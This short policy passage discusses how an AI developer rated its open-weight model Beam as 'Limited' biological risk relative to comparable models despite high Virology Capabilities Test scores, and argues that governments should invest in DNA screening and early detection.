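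Reflection used this kind of reasoning when it released Beam. It rated the biological risk as "Limited", which under its policy means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model can receive that rating and still be quite capable. Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and two other open models scored even higher.

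If every developer judged its models this way, the first to release a model with a dangerous ability would bear almost all the responsibility.

A government that wants to limit the total risk therefore has a reason to invest in DNA screening and early detection, which work the same way whichever model an attacker used.
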